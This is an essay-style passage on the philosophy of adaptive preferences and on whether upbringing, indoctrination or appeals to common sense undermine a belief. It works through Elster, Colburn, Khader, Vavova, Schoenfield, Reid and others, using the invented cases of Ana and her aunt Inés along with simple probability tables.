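It is also unclear how much adaptation distorts what deprived people say about their lives. In *The validity of subjective assessments of deprivation* (2025), Tadashi Hirai compared deprived and better-off people in cities of three emerging economies and concluded that deprived people's own assessments were valid. Crettaz (2013) used Swiss household data from 2006 to 2010 and found that lowered expectations often biased subjective indicators, though the bias varied greatly between measures and was small for general life satisfaction. Few people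 in Switzerland are destitute, so the Swiss result may not apply to workers at a brick kiln in Kerala. Still, these studies are a reason not to dismiss someone's contentment merely because she is poor.

### A career that was closed

Suppose Ana's eldest aunt, Inés, wanted to be a doctor when she was seventeen. Her father would pay for her brothers to go to university but not for her, so she became a village schoolteacher. At sixty she says that hospitals are miserable places where nobody does much good, and that she wouldn't exchange her forty years teaching seven-year-olds for anything.

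On Elster's view, Inés's preference would lack autonomy if a mechanism like the fox's had produced it. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never properly explains what autonomy is. Elster treats it as whatever remains after we remove the desires that bad mechanisms have shaped, which doesn't explain why those mechanisms are bad. Colburn also doubts that a preference lacks autonomy simply because the process that formed it was unconscious. People seldom set out to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that eating lunch because they are hungry makes them less autonomous.

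Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's preference once she became aware of it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it because it is nice. A woman who learns about the advertisements may find other reasons to want one, or come to resent the craving. Either way, the advertisements alone no longer explain a preference she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew his only reason for thinking so was that he couldn't reach them.

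This test gives different results for Inés's two remarks. If she began to despise hospitals in the week her father refused to pay, and has no other grounds, she could hardly keep her opinion once she realised this. But she can admit that she would never have entered a classroom if her father had been fairer, and still love teaching just as much. If she had deliberately taught herself to love it, that would be character planning, which Colburn thinks can support autonomy.

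However, Colburn's test concerns only how the influence works, so someone could knowingly train herself to expect almost nothing and still pass. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's related worry about *self-abnegation*, in which a person with few options consciously eliminates desires that would only make her unhappy. Colburn can reply that he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient. That is fair, but it means that passing the test doesn't settle whether a preference has authority.

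Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal shows which ones are worth pursuing. On this view, if Inés thinks about how she came to love teaching and endorses that preference, she has good reason to keep teaching. Bruckner also disputes the view that people waste their lives if they aim below their talents to avoid frustration.

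This fits Inés at sixty, who would gain little from pining for medical school. But narrow circumstances can produce the endorsement itself, as with the Deferential Wife. Bruckner acknowledges that the notion needs more work, since people can reflectively endorse irrational things, and requiring them to have full information about every alternative would demand too much.

Serene Khader thinks that autonomy is the wrong place to look. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argued that defining adaptive preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong ones and gives public institutions poor guidance, and that identifying them requires a theory of the good. She supplied a deliberately minimal one in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which Ann Cudd reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An adaptive preference of the kind that concerns Khader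 is one that

1. is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
2. arose in conditions that hinder basic flourishing;
3. might change if the person examined it and experienced better conditions.

On Khader's account, an adaptive preference need not be irrational or unconscious, and the person need not have belittled the options she couldn't have. Khader wouldn't object to Inés's preference for teaching, however unjust her father was, because a teacher can flourish. She would object if Inés had instead stayed at home, eaten whatever her brothers left, and trained herself to be content with that, provided Inés might give up this preference in better conditions. The objection would hold even if Inés knew exactly how she had acquired the preference. Khader admits that people who really don't want to flourish are difficult for her theory.

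The table shows where these verdicts differ.

| Inés's attitude at sixty | Is the influence covert? | Does the preference conflict with basic flourishing? | Would she endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She scorns medicine, for no reason except that she couldn't study it | yes | no | probably not |
| She loves teaching and knows how she came to it | no | no | yes |
| She has taught herself to be content with leftovers | no | yes | perhaps |

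Colburn objects to the case in the first row, but Khader doesn't. In the third row, Khader objects, but the case passes Colburn's test, and Bruckner would leave the matter to Inés. They agree only about the second row, which is probably the most common case in ordinary life.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) thinks focusing on adaptation is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the typical examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. The case of Inés gives him some support. If living on leftovers is bad for her, it would presumably be just as bad for a neighbour who had wanted to live that way from the start, with every other option open. And Inés's love of teaching is adaptive but seems fine.

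Some adaptation may involve a mistake of its own, though. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to Dorsey, gives the example of a car buyer who cares more about fuel efficiency than an elegant interior because she has a long commute. If she can't get the efficient car, she has a reason to buy the elegant one but no reason to decide that efficiency matters less, because her commute is as long as before. Likewise, the father's refusal gave Inés a reason to find another career but no information about hospitals. This explains what is wrong with her scorn better than the mere fact that she adapted. But Dorsey could answer that the fault is then bad reasoning, and people also reason badly when all their options are open.

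The verdict may also depend on when one asks. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) argues that, because some experiences transform people, the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in her life and good for her when judged from another. At seventeen, Inés had good reason to dread losing interest in medicine. Now that she has taught for forty years, teaching may be better for her than medicine would be.

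Her father still can't use her happiness as an excuse. Elster asked what other people may do to the fox, and here the history of a preference seems to matter even if the preference doesn't harm the person who has it. If Inés lost interest in medicine because her father kept her out of it, her lack of interest can't show that he was right to do so. Her preference for teaching can be an excellent reason for her to keep teaching, but it doesn't justify keeping other girls in the village out of university.

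### Who decides that somebody has adapted?

Many critics think the label is insulting because it treats adults as if they didn't know what was good for them. Khader shares some of this worry. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes development writers who say girls in sub-Saharan Africa and Vietnam struggle to finish school because they can't make decisions or imagine new futures. She says such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South.

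In her book, Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation would choose the same thing in any situation. They overlook that she may have to give up one part of a good life to keep another. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader's example of a forced trade-off is a woman who risks exposure to HIV because angering her husband could cost her her income and her physical safety. She doesn't prefer the risk, and she would presumably choose differently if she had money of her own and somewhere safe to go. To find out what she wants, an outsider would have to ask about options she doesn't have.

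Khader responds in *Adaptive Preferences* to those who would drop the concept altogether. She argues that a good theory can allow for these mistakes if it considers the obstacles people face and assumes that they generally want to flourish. In her view, people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. For example, a woman who thinks it right to eat last may still insist that her daughter go to school.

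Cudd objects that Khader infers what people's preferences are like from how it is right or useful to treat them. It may be disrespectful to tell a woman that her preference isn't autonomous, but that doesn't show that the preference is autonomous. She also asks why we should call a preference adaptive if it is a rational response to bad conditions, since only the conditions are then at fault.

Ordinary people seem fairly willing to credit others with agency. The survey study *Adaptive Preferences* asked laypeople about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted to it, but tended to see her attitude as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. They also showed some tendency to blame her, so respecting someone's agency isn't always the kinder response.

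Doctors face this problem when a patient asks for a procedure she might not want in a fairer world. Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, thinks they tend either to override the request for the patient's own good or to accept it because it makes sense to her. Heidarifar proposes first asking how the preference came to make sense in her circumstances, whether she has realistic alternatives, and what would have to change if she has none. These questions draw attention to things a hospital or government might be able to fix. Heidarifar says they don't give a single answer, and the doctor must still decide whether to grant the request now.

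Sometimes the alternative to what people prefer isn't available to anyone. *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument* (Zhou, 2025) discusses ectogenesis, the complete development of a child outside the body. This is not yet possible for humans, but in 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive in a "biobag" for up to four weeks. Zhou argues that some women's preference for pregnancy over ectogenesis may be adaptive, harmful and shaped by injustice, partly because many people still treat childbearing as part of being a woman. This may be true, but one could suspect almost any preference for the status quo on the same grounds. Zhou's practical proposal to keep expanding people's choices is easier to accept, and it would also produce better evidence about what they want.

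For Inés, the equivalent would have been a place at medical school. If somebody had offered her one at twenty-five and she had kept teaching, we would know that she didn't prefer teaching merely because she had no alternative. But she might still have turned it down because she had grown up believing medicine was for men.

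## Does learning that a belief came from one's upbringing give a reason to doubt it?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill remarked that the causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He was criticising people who distrust their own judgment but confidently trust "the world", meaning the part of it they know, such as their sect or social class. He complained that it never worries them that an accident of birth usually decided which part that was.

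In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he used his own judgment and came to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. An analytic truth, such as "bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what the words mean, while a synthetic one, such as "the bachelor next door is lonely", depends on how the world is. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. So "in some sense of 'because', and in some sense of 'Oxford'", he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

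*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) uses Cohen's story to introduce the problem. An *irrelevant influence* affects a person's belief but has no bearing on whether that belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Ana's childhood has no bearing on whether people who never marry end up unhappy, but it is excellent evidence for her belief that her aunts pity bachelors. An irrelevant influence can also push someone away from the beliefs he was raised with, as when he becomes a staunch atheist because his parents were so devout.

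### The genetic fallacy

One reply to Cohen is that he commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. If Ana's aunt reads in a horoscope that it will rain on Saturday, it may still rain on Saturday. Similarly, someone who tells Ana "you only think that because of how you grew up" hasn't shown that she is wrong.

But Ana should stop relying on the forecast once she learns that it came from a horoscope. Her aunt's word was her only reason for expecting rain, so criticising the source also criticises that reason. The charge of fallacy is stronger when a person has other grounds for a belief, as Cohen did, because he had studied the arguments.

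The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who wrote about autonomy) thought that someone in Cohen's position need not worry. If the arguments are good, they remain good after he learns what inclined him to accept them, and he can "count it as a piece of luck" that his education pointed him in the right direction.

Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. Suppose a woman learns that somebody hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis isn't evidence about Maine, but she should become less sure about its capital. She should also become less sure of what she learned from a biology textbook if she discovers that it is badly out of date. Philosophers call such discoveries *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how good a person's evidence or reasoning is. A belief's origin can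 be a reason to trust one's own assessment of the arguments less, although it is a fallacy to infer from the origin that the belief is false.

### The argument in steps

Applied to Ana, the argument from irrelevant influences goes roughly like this:

1. Ana believes that people who never marry end up unhappy because of how she grew up, and she would have believed otherwise if she had grown up elsewhere.
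2. How she grew up has no bearing on whether such people end up unhappy.
3. If something with no bearing on the truth of a belief explains why a person holds it, she has good reason to doubt it.
4. So Ana has good reason to doubt her belief.

The research on twins, adopted children and immigrants' daughters makes step 1 plausible for many beliefs, and step 2 is hard to deny. But something irrelevant has influenced nearly every belief anyone has, so if step 3 is true as it stands, people should doubt nearly all their beliefs. Most philosophers who discuss the problem therefore reject or restrict step 3, though they disagree about how.

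### White: the real worry is something else

Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), argues that a belief's origin is not in itself a reason to doubt it. Learning the origin may prompt a person to look at her evidence again, or draw her attention to some other ground for doubt, such as an unreliable source or well-informed people who disagree with her. On White's view, Cohen's reason for doubt is that many clever philosophers reject the distinction, and he could have learned that without knowing why he himself accepted it.

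White tests this by supposing that Harvard had no graduate students, but that Cohen had good reason to think any it did have would reject the distinction. Cohen should still worry, and White argues that he would still be worrying about disagreement, only with people who don't exist. Vavova finds this unconvincing because someone could have disagreed about anything. And if a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, the lack of disagreement would be no comfort. She thinks disagreement and irrelevant influences are two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake, and that a person can have one without the other.

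*Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson, 2016) raises a practical objection. Reminding a devout Christian that many intelligent people reject her religion is unlikely to tell her anything new. She will probably think she has already taken them into account, and her faith may incline her to underrate them. But asking how she acquired her faith could lead her to facts she has never considered.

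### Schoenfield: there may be two rational answers

In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response. Suppose someone is counting ravens and every one so far has been black. If the evidence always permitted only one response, there would have to be an exact number, perhaps 28, at which it became rational to believe that all ravens are black, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify that number by reasoning. People also weigh evidence by different standards. One may care most about how much a theory explains, and another about how simple it is. On Schoenfield's view, if both sets of standards are reasonable, the two people can rationally reach opposite conclusions.

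Schoenfield's main case is a woman who grew up in a religious community and has thought at length about the arguments for God's existence. The woman learns that she finds them convincing only because of that community, and that with a different childhood she would have considered the same arguments and become an atheist. Schoenfield assumes without argument that the evidence permits both conclusions. If so, the woman's belief would have been rational either way, and learning about her upbringing gives her no reason to think she reasoned badly.

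Compare a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug that distorts reasoning in her coffee. She should be less confident in her answer, because a logic problem has only one rational answer and she may well have missed it.

The obvious reply is that the religious woman should care whether her belief is true, and that its being rational is little comfort if she could just as rationally have believed the opposite. Schoenfield thinks this asks for too much. She imagines a perfectly rational man alone in a cave, with no community to influence him, who considers the arguments and concludes that God exists, but recognises that he could rationally have concluded the opposite. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no reason to expect that he reached the true answer rather than the other rational one. So if the religious woman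 must give up her belief because she lacks such a reason, he must too, and the evidence would never permit both answers. Some people will happily accept that, because being agnostic seems at least as sensible as picking a side when the evidence supports two opposite conclusions equally well.

Permissivism also has an odd consequence, which Schoenfield discusses. A permissivist wouldn't take a pill that gave her new standards of reasoning, even reasonable ones, because by her present standards the new ones are less likely to lead her to the truth. But Schoenfield thinks that if she discovers she took such a pill years ago, she has no reason to abandon the beliefs it gave her. Learning that a belief came from one's upbringing is rather like discovering that one took the pill.

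Schoenfield is less sure that Cohen can set doubt aside. Cohen formed his belief as an adult with standards of his own, and Oxford may have led him to a conclusion that conflicts with them. Early beliefs are less likely to conflict with the rest of a person's thinking, because people build that thinking around them. This may be right about consistency, but it is awkward for anyone worried about conditioning, because it implies that the earlier and more thoroughly a community instills a belief, the less reason there is to doubt it.

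### Vavova: there must be evidence of a mistake

Vavova thinks permissivism leaves people fewer ways to go wrong but doesn't remove the problem. A person can still violate her own standards through bias or wishful thinking, and an irrelevant influence may be evidence that she has done so or that her belief is false.

She describes a psychology experiment in which participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One participant takes the data as overwhelming evidence that they do and buys a puppy for her grandmother. When she gets home, she reads an email in which the experimenters explain that half the participants saw hidden cues in the video that primed them to read the data this way, and that all of those participants were convinced. The experimenters can't tell her which group she was in.

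She can't dismiss the email by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the unprimed group. Suppose she would have started out 50% confident that pet therapy works, and that unprimed people judge such data correctly 90% of the time. If she knew she was unprimed, she could be 90% confident. With an even chance of being in either group, she would be convinced 95% of the time if pet therapy works and 55% of the time if it doesn't, so her confidence should be 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63%. It should be about 72% if the experimenters had primed only 30% of the participants, and about 57% if they had primed 70%.

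The experimenter might have been primed too, just as she might be a brain in a vat, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova's principle depends on this difference between a mistake that is merely possible and one that a person has some reason to think probable. According to the principle, someone who has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something must adjust her confidence to match, as far as she can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments that led her to it.

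By this principle, Cohen probably should have been less confident. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of the schools was teaching its students the wrong view, and he could work out which only by relying on the disputed arguments. If the schools were the same size and all their students followed their teachers, half the students would be wrong.

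He could have stayed confident if he had separate grounds for trusting Oxford more. Suppose Harvard's W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction, had been extremely charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a terrible bore. The Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt their teacher's opinion out of admiration. Vavova doesn't suggest that this was true, only that it would have been the right kind of reason to trust Oxford more.

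### How much is an upbringing worth as evidence?

Suppose that Ana would give her belief about unmarried people a probability of 0.5 if she left aside what she grew up thinking. Let *t* be the probability that an upbringing like hers would instil the belief if it were true, and *f* the probability that it would do so if the belief were false. Given that she has the belief, the probability that it is true is

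0.5*t* ÷ (0.5*t* + 0.5*f*) = *t* ÷ (*t* + *f*).

| Chance of acquiring the belief if it is true (*t*) | Chance of acquiring it if it is false (*f*) | Probability that it is true, given that she holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

In the first row, Ana's family would have taught her to pity bachelors whatever bachelors' lives were like. Her holding the belief is then no evidence for it, and if she has no other grounds, her confidence should return to 0.5, which may be a steep drop if she was nearly certain. It shouldn't fall below 0.5, because people who call this kind of argument a genetic fallacy are right that a worthless source isn't evidence against what it supports.

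In the second row, the family usually passes the belief on if it is true but much less often if it is false, perhaps because the aunts would have stopped saying "poor man" after meeting a few contented bachelors. Her upbringing is therefore some evidence that the belief is true. In the third row, the community is more likely to teach the belief if it is false.

The result depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*, not on how strong the influence is. If the two chances were 0.09 and 0.03, the result would still be 0.75. So Ana's belief could still probably be true even if she believed whatever her aunts told her, provided that what they told her depended on the facts. Evidence about how far upbringing shapes beliefs can't show whether any of them is doubtful, because it doesn't show whether the community's views depend on the facts.

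### Indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson think that people who say "you only believe that because of how you grew up" often mean something worse than that the belief is an accident of birth. They describe Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once introduced him to Margaret Fuller's *Woman in the Nineteenth Century*, and he was sympathetic until his seminary teachers reprimanded him for it. When the aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he grew up, she is accusing his teachers of training him not to consider the alternative.

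In DiPaolo and Simpson's account, teachers who indoctrinate discourage critical questions and treat accepting a belief as a matter of loyalty. They teach pupils to trust people who share the belief and distrust those who don't. They also attach pride to accepting it and shame to rejecting it, and repeat it far more than ordinary teaching requires. Indoctrination comes in degrees, and a school may use some of these methods without the others. A father who sternly forbids his toddler to touch the stove isn't indoctrinating her, because she is too young to follow his reasons and the order won't stop her from reasoning later.

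By these criteria, Ana's upbringing seems fairly mild. Her aunts repeated themselves, and their laughter at the neighbour's small wedding made having one seem somewhat shameful, but she could presumably have asked whether the bachelor next door was actually unhappy.

DiPaolo and Simpson argue that real-world indoctrination is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think everyone should accept this, including believers, because a Christian who looks at all the communities that practice indoctrination will find that most of them teach doctrines she rejects. They compare an indoctrinated person to someone who reads a surprising headline about Hillary Clinton's campaign spending, becomes 90% confident that it is true, and then learns that it came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. That reader should conclude that the headline is probably false,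 rather than merely ignore it.

The comparison with a satirist, who chooses headlines because they aren't true, seems too strong. Suppose there are ten rival doctrines, exactly one of which is true, and ten equally large communities that each indoctrinate their children in a different one. Nine tenths of the children will have a false belief. But each doctrine had only a one-in-ten chance of being true to begin with, and learning that a community indoctrinates its children in it doesn't lower that chance. This is the first row of the table with a lower starting probability.

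To show that indoctrination is worse than useless as evidence, DiPaolo and Simpson would need to show that communities are more likely to use it to teach false beliefs than true ones. This is plausible, since people with good arguments have less need to forbid questions, but it is an additional claim. They accept that most of their case for revising indoctrinated beliefs would hold even if indoctrination were merely unreliable. A child who was certain of one of the ten doctrines would still have to lower their confidence to one in ten.

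### Judging a community with beliefs it supplied

To estimate *f*, Ana has to judge what her family would have said if unmarried people had been happy, but her family influenced her idea of what a happy person looks like. In more extreme cases, a community also teaches its members how to dismiss the evidence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom DiPaolo and Simpson quote, grew up in a deeply racist community. He writes that a child there who met an obviously brilliant black person might be told that the person "must have some white blood". After he moved away at eighteen, Buchanan came to see that the racist worldview rested on falsehoods, and he felt betrayed by his parents and teachers.

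Ana could try to set aside everything her community taught her and start again. But she also learned language and arithmetic from other people, and without those skills she couldn't read a survey. White concluded that, to avoid a very general scepticism, people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova replies that this conflates two demands. The first requires a person to give up a belief *unless* she has independent reason to think she is reliable about such matters. Nobody could meet that demand for all their beliefs at once. The second requires her to revise a belief *if* she has independent reason to think she is unreliable. Vavova accepts only the second, which allows Ana to use everything she knows except what is in doubt.

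Vavova herself describes a case that shows the weakness of this solution. In it, all of Cohen's beliefs rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, like an upside-down pyramid. If he set that belief aside, he would have nothing left to judge it with, so he could have no independent reason to doubt it and wouldn't need to revise it. Vavova thinks this is the right result, because someone who can take nothing for granted can't evaluate anything. But a child from a closed sect might be in nearly the same position, with every other belief depending on the sect's doctrine. Under this principle, as under Schoenfield's view, the people whose upbringing was most thorough need to revise their beliefs the least. This may be unavoidable, since they have less to reason with until they learn more from someone else.

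Deciding how much to set aside is also a problem in ordinary cases. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, imagines someone who has moved into a house and knows that the previous occupant, Vickers, has left, although letters for her keep arriving. If he ignored all his reasons for thinking that she had left, the letters would be good evidence that she still lived there, but they shouldn't make him any less sure that she has gone. McKenna therefore amends Vavova's principle so that a person sets aside only the evidence and reasoning that the new information undermines. The letters don't undermine what he saw when he looked round the house, but learning that he had been accidentally swallowing LSD since he moved in might.

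Under the amendment, Ana should give less weight to her aunts' opinion if she learns that they had known only one bachelor. She needn't disregard what she has seen of her unmarried colleagues.

McKenna applies the amended principle to politics in the United States, where there is some independent evidence about reliability. In a 2017 survey, 97% of liberal Democrats thought that global warming was happening, compared with 42% of conservative Republicans. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people on the left tended to believe that scientists agree humans are causing it, while people on the right tended to believe that scientists are divided. But people on the left also tended to deny that experts agree there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, and people on the right were less inclined to deny it. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported that experts agree on both points. So people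 who judge the science by their politics end up with a true belief about one subject and a false belief about the other.

McKenna concludes that a liberal who discovers that she accepts global warming for this reason should be less confident about it, even though she is right. Separate grounds for the belief could restore her confidence, but McKenna warns that these are harder to acquire than they seem, because people's politics also affect how they judge new evidence and whom they count as an expert. McKenna admits that a handful of topics is a small sample for judging anyone's reliability. Still, both sides can use the National Academy's reports as a standard that neither of them invented, and Cohen had nothing comparable.

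### A reason to check

People often know too little about an influence to say how much it should change their minds. Yarandi (2023) calls these situations *gray cases* and argues that they can give a person a reason to act rather than a reason to give up the belief. One example is Silvia, a historian of medicine with no interest in politics, whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read the documents tells her that she believes them only because of her upbringing. The remark doesn't require Silvia to abandon her conclusion, but it gives her a reason to find out more about the influence or to look for further evidence that would make it unimportant.

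Yarandi also describes Jane, a researcher who has concluded from library documents that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. Jane hears that somebody has replaced historical documents with forgeries in one of the city's eight hundred libraries. The chance that it was the library she used is about one in eight hundred, which is far too small to make her drop the belief but gives her a reason to call the library and check. If the receptionist tells her that more than 90% of its historical documents were already forgeries when she began her research, she must give up the belief. "You only believe that because of how you grew up" is usually about as informative as the initial report that one of the eight hundred libraries had forgeries.

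Suppose Ana thinks her family is equally likely to be like the one in the first row of the table, which would have taught her the belief whether or not it was true, or the one in the second, which paid some attention to the facts. The chance that she would acquire the belief is then 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 on average if it is false, so the probability that it is true is 0.6. That probability will fall to 0.5 if she learns that her family is the first kind, and rise to 0.75 if she learns that it is the second.

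On Yarandi's account, such a reason makes checking the belief worthwhile but not obligatory. Jane could lose interest in Catherine the Great and never check, without doing anything wrong. This is less convincing when someone is about to act on the belief. If Ana is close to accepting a proposal mainly because she is afraid of ending up like the bachelor next door, she would be careless not to check. Yarandi could answer that the obligation then comes from what is at stake for Ana, just as a professional historian's duty to check comes from her job.

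### What Ana can find out

Ana could begin by asking her aunts how many people they have known who never married, and whether any of them seemed content. If they mention a cheerful unmarried cousin but say she was hiding her unhappiness, they would probably have said "poor man" about the bachelor next door whatever he was like. In that case, *f* is close to *t*, and her upbringing gives her almost no evidence about unmarried people. If one aunt says she envied the unmarried until she nursed three of them in old age, Ana has learned something about unmarried people as well as about her aunt.

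Outside evidence soon matters more than what her aunts' opinion was worth. Suppose she finds a careful study that follows people into old age, and judges that its results would be twenty times as likely if her belief were false as if it were true. If she started at 0.5, the probability that her belief is true falls to about 0.05. If she started at 0.75 because she trusted her aunts, it falls to about 0.13. If the study had favoured her belief by the same margin, the probability would have risen to about 0.95 or 0.98.

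Cohen couldn't look up the answer in a study, and neither can someone who wonders whether she believes in God only because of her parents. Irrelevant influences are most troubling on questions like these, where little outside evidence can outweigh them. Reasonable disagreement is also most plausible on these questions, so a person's response to the worry will depend a good deal on whether she finds Schoenfield or Vavova more convincing.

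Even Ana could dismiss the study's evidence by deciding that the unmarried people in it were also pretending to be happy. And if she drops the belief only because her colleagues in the city find it quaint, she should test their view the same way as her aunts', by asking whether her colleagues would still say that unmarried people are happy if it weren't true.

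## Is "it's just common sense" a warning sign?

When Ana asks her aunt Inés how she knows that people who never marry end up unhappy, Inés answers that it's just common sense. She would probably answer the same way if Ana asked how she knows that wet stairs are slippery. Neither answer gives a reason. Inés is claiming she doesn't need one, because any sensible person can see she is right.

Gunn (2015), in *A Note On The Senses*, traces the term "common sense" to Aristotle, for whom it was a faculty for perceiving qualities such as shape and movement, which people can both see and feel. Today it usually means what all sensible people know. *How “Common” is Common Sense*, from the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, points out that this definition is circular, because people recognise a sensible person by her common sense. So Inés can always reply that anyone who disagrees with her about bachelors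 isn't being sensible.

### Beliefs without an inventory

The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci distrusted common sense because people collect it without noticing. In *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* (1932), which he wrote in a Fascist prison, he describes each person as the product of a history that has left "an infinity of traces gathered together without the advantage of an inventory". The same person may hold both principles of modern science and centuries-old village prejudices. In a note published in *The Modern Prince*, Gramsci calls common sense the "folk-lore" of philosophy, made partly of earlier religions, popular heresies and discarded science. Inés's opinion of bachelors might similarly combine a sermon, a film and a memory of the days when a man without a wife had nobody to cook for him. *Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937)* (2022) argues that common sense persists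 largely because it seems spontaneous.

Gramsci thought common sense had a sound core, which he called "good sense". When people tell someone to take a misfortune "philosophically", they are partly recommending resignation, but also that he think before he acts. Gramsci's remedy for the rest of common sense was to draw up the missing inventory, make one's views consistent and bring them up to the level of the most advanced modern thought. That requires knowing which thought is advanced, and his own notes show how hard this is. He writes that a person who speaks only a dialect has a provincial and fossilised view of the world. Few linguists would accept that now, and it looks like one of the traces he was warning about.

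The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied a similar suspicion to whole societies in "Common Sense as a Cultural System" (1975). He argued that common sense is a body of ideas that differs from place to place, though people mistake it for plain fact that anyone could see without a theory. One of his examples compares how three societies regarded people born with both male and female physical features. Americans tended to be horrified and to want the condition corrected. The Navajo regarded such people with awe and expected them to bring prosperity. The Pokot of Kenya thought of them as a mistake, like a badly made pot, and took little further interest. The physical facts were the same in all three societies, and to people in each, their own reaction seemed to follow from those facts.

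What counts as common sense also changes over time. John Dewey, whose essay appears beside Geertz's in *On Common Sense*, argued that no sharp line separates common sense from science, because each keeps changing the other. Doctors once disagreed about whether germs cause disease, and now parents think it's common sense to make children wash their hands.

The sociologist Duncan Watts complains instead that common sense can justify one kind of behaviour and its opposite equally well, according to Social Science Space. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2011), he borrows an example from Paul Lazarsfeld, who in 1949 reviewed a huge study of American soldiers in the Second World War. Lazarsfeld first told his readers that men from the country had been in better spirits in the army than men from cities. This seems obvious, since country men were used to getting up early and sleeping rough. He then revealed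 that the study had found the reverse, which seems just as obvious, since city men were used to crowds and to taking orders from a boss.

If a result and its opposite would both have seemed obvious, seeming obvious is no evidence for either. Suppose Ana told Inés that unmarried people were happier than married ones. Inés might not believe it, but one of her sisters could easily say "of course, they have nobody to quarrel with". Lazarsfeld's trick wouldn't work with wet stairs, because nobody would find it obvious that they were safer than dry ones.

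### Beliefs that are surer than the arguments against them

In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended common sense against sceptical arguments like Hume's, which seemed to leave people with no good reason to believe in a world outside their own minds. Reid held that people cannot help believing certain things, such as that the objects they clearly perceive exist, that they really did what they distinctly remember doing, and that other people have minds. Nobody can prove these beliefs without relying on some of them. But a sceptic who argues against them relies on reason, and Reid asked why the sceptic should trust reason more than perception when both come from the same source.

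In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid suggested how to recognise such beliefs. Learned and unlearned people in every nation share them, and nobody can get through the day without them. Their opposites seem absurd as well as false. The beliefs also appear so early in life that neither education nor bad reasoning could have produced them. This last sign is a test for conditioning, but a less reliable one than Reid thought. *The Native Language of Social Cognition* (Kinzler and colleagues, 2007) reports that babies of five or six months already look longer at someone who has spoken their parents' language than at someone who has spoken a foreign one. They must have picked up that preference from the people around them.

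Inés's belief does badly on all of Reid's tests. Plenty of people reject it, its opposite isn't absurd, she could run her household without it, and toddlers don't hold it. But lists of common-sense truths can easily include too much. Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, quotes from one by James Beattie, another Scottish philosopher of Reid's time. It includes "I exist", that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, and that ingratitude deserves blame and punishment. The third could be an example in one of Geertz's comparisons.

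The English philosopher G. E. Moore took a similar position in *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925). He listed things he was certain of, such as that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. Some philosophers had argued that nobody could know such things. Moore replied that he was surer of them than of any premise in those arguments.

Suppose a valid argument leads from three premises to the conclusion that Inés has no hands, and each premise seems 90% likely to her. If she does have hands, at least one premise must be false, and the chance of that is at most 10% + 10% + 10%, or 30%. But Inés is over 99% sure that she has hands, so she has to revise at least one of these opinions. The argument doesn't show which one, and Moore's advice is to keep the one she is surest of.

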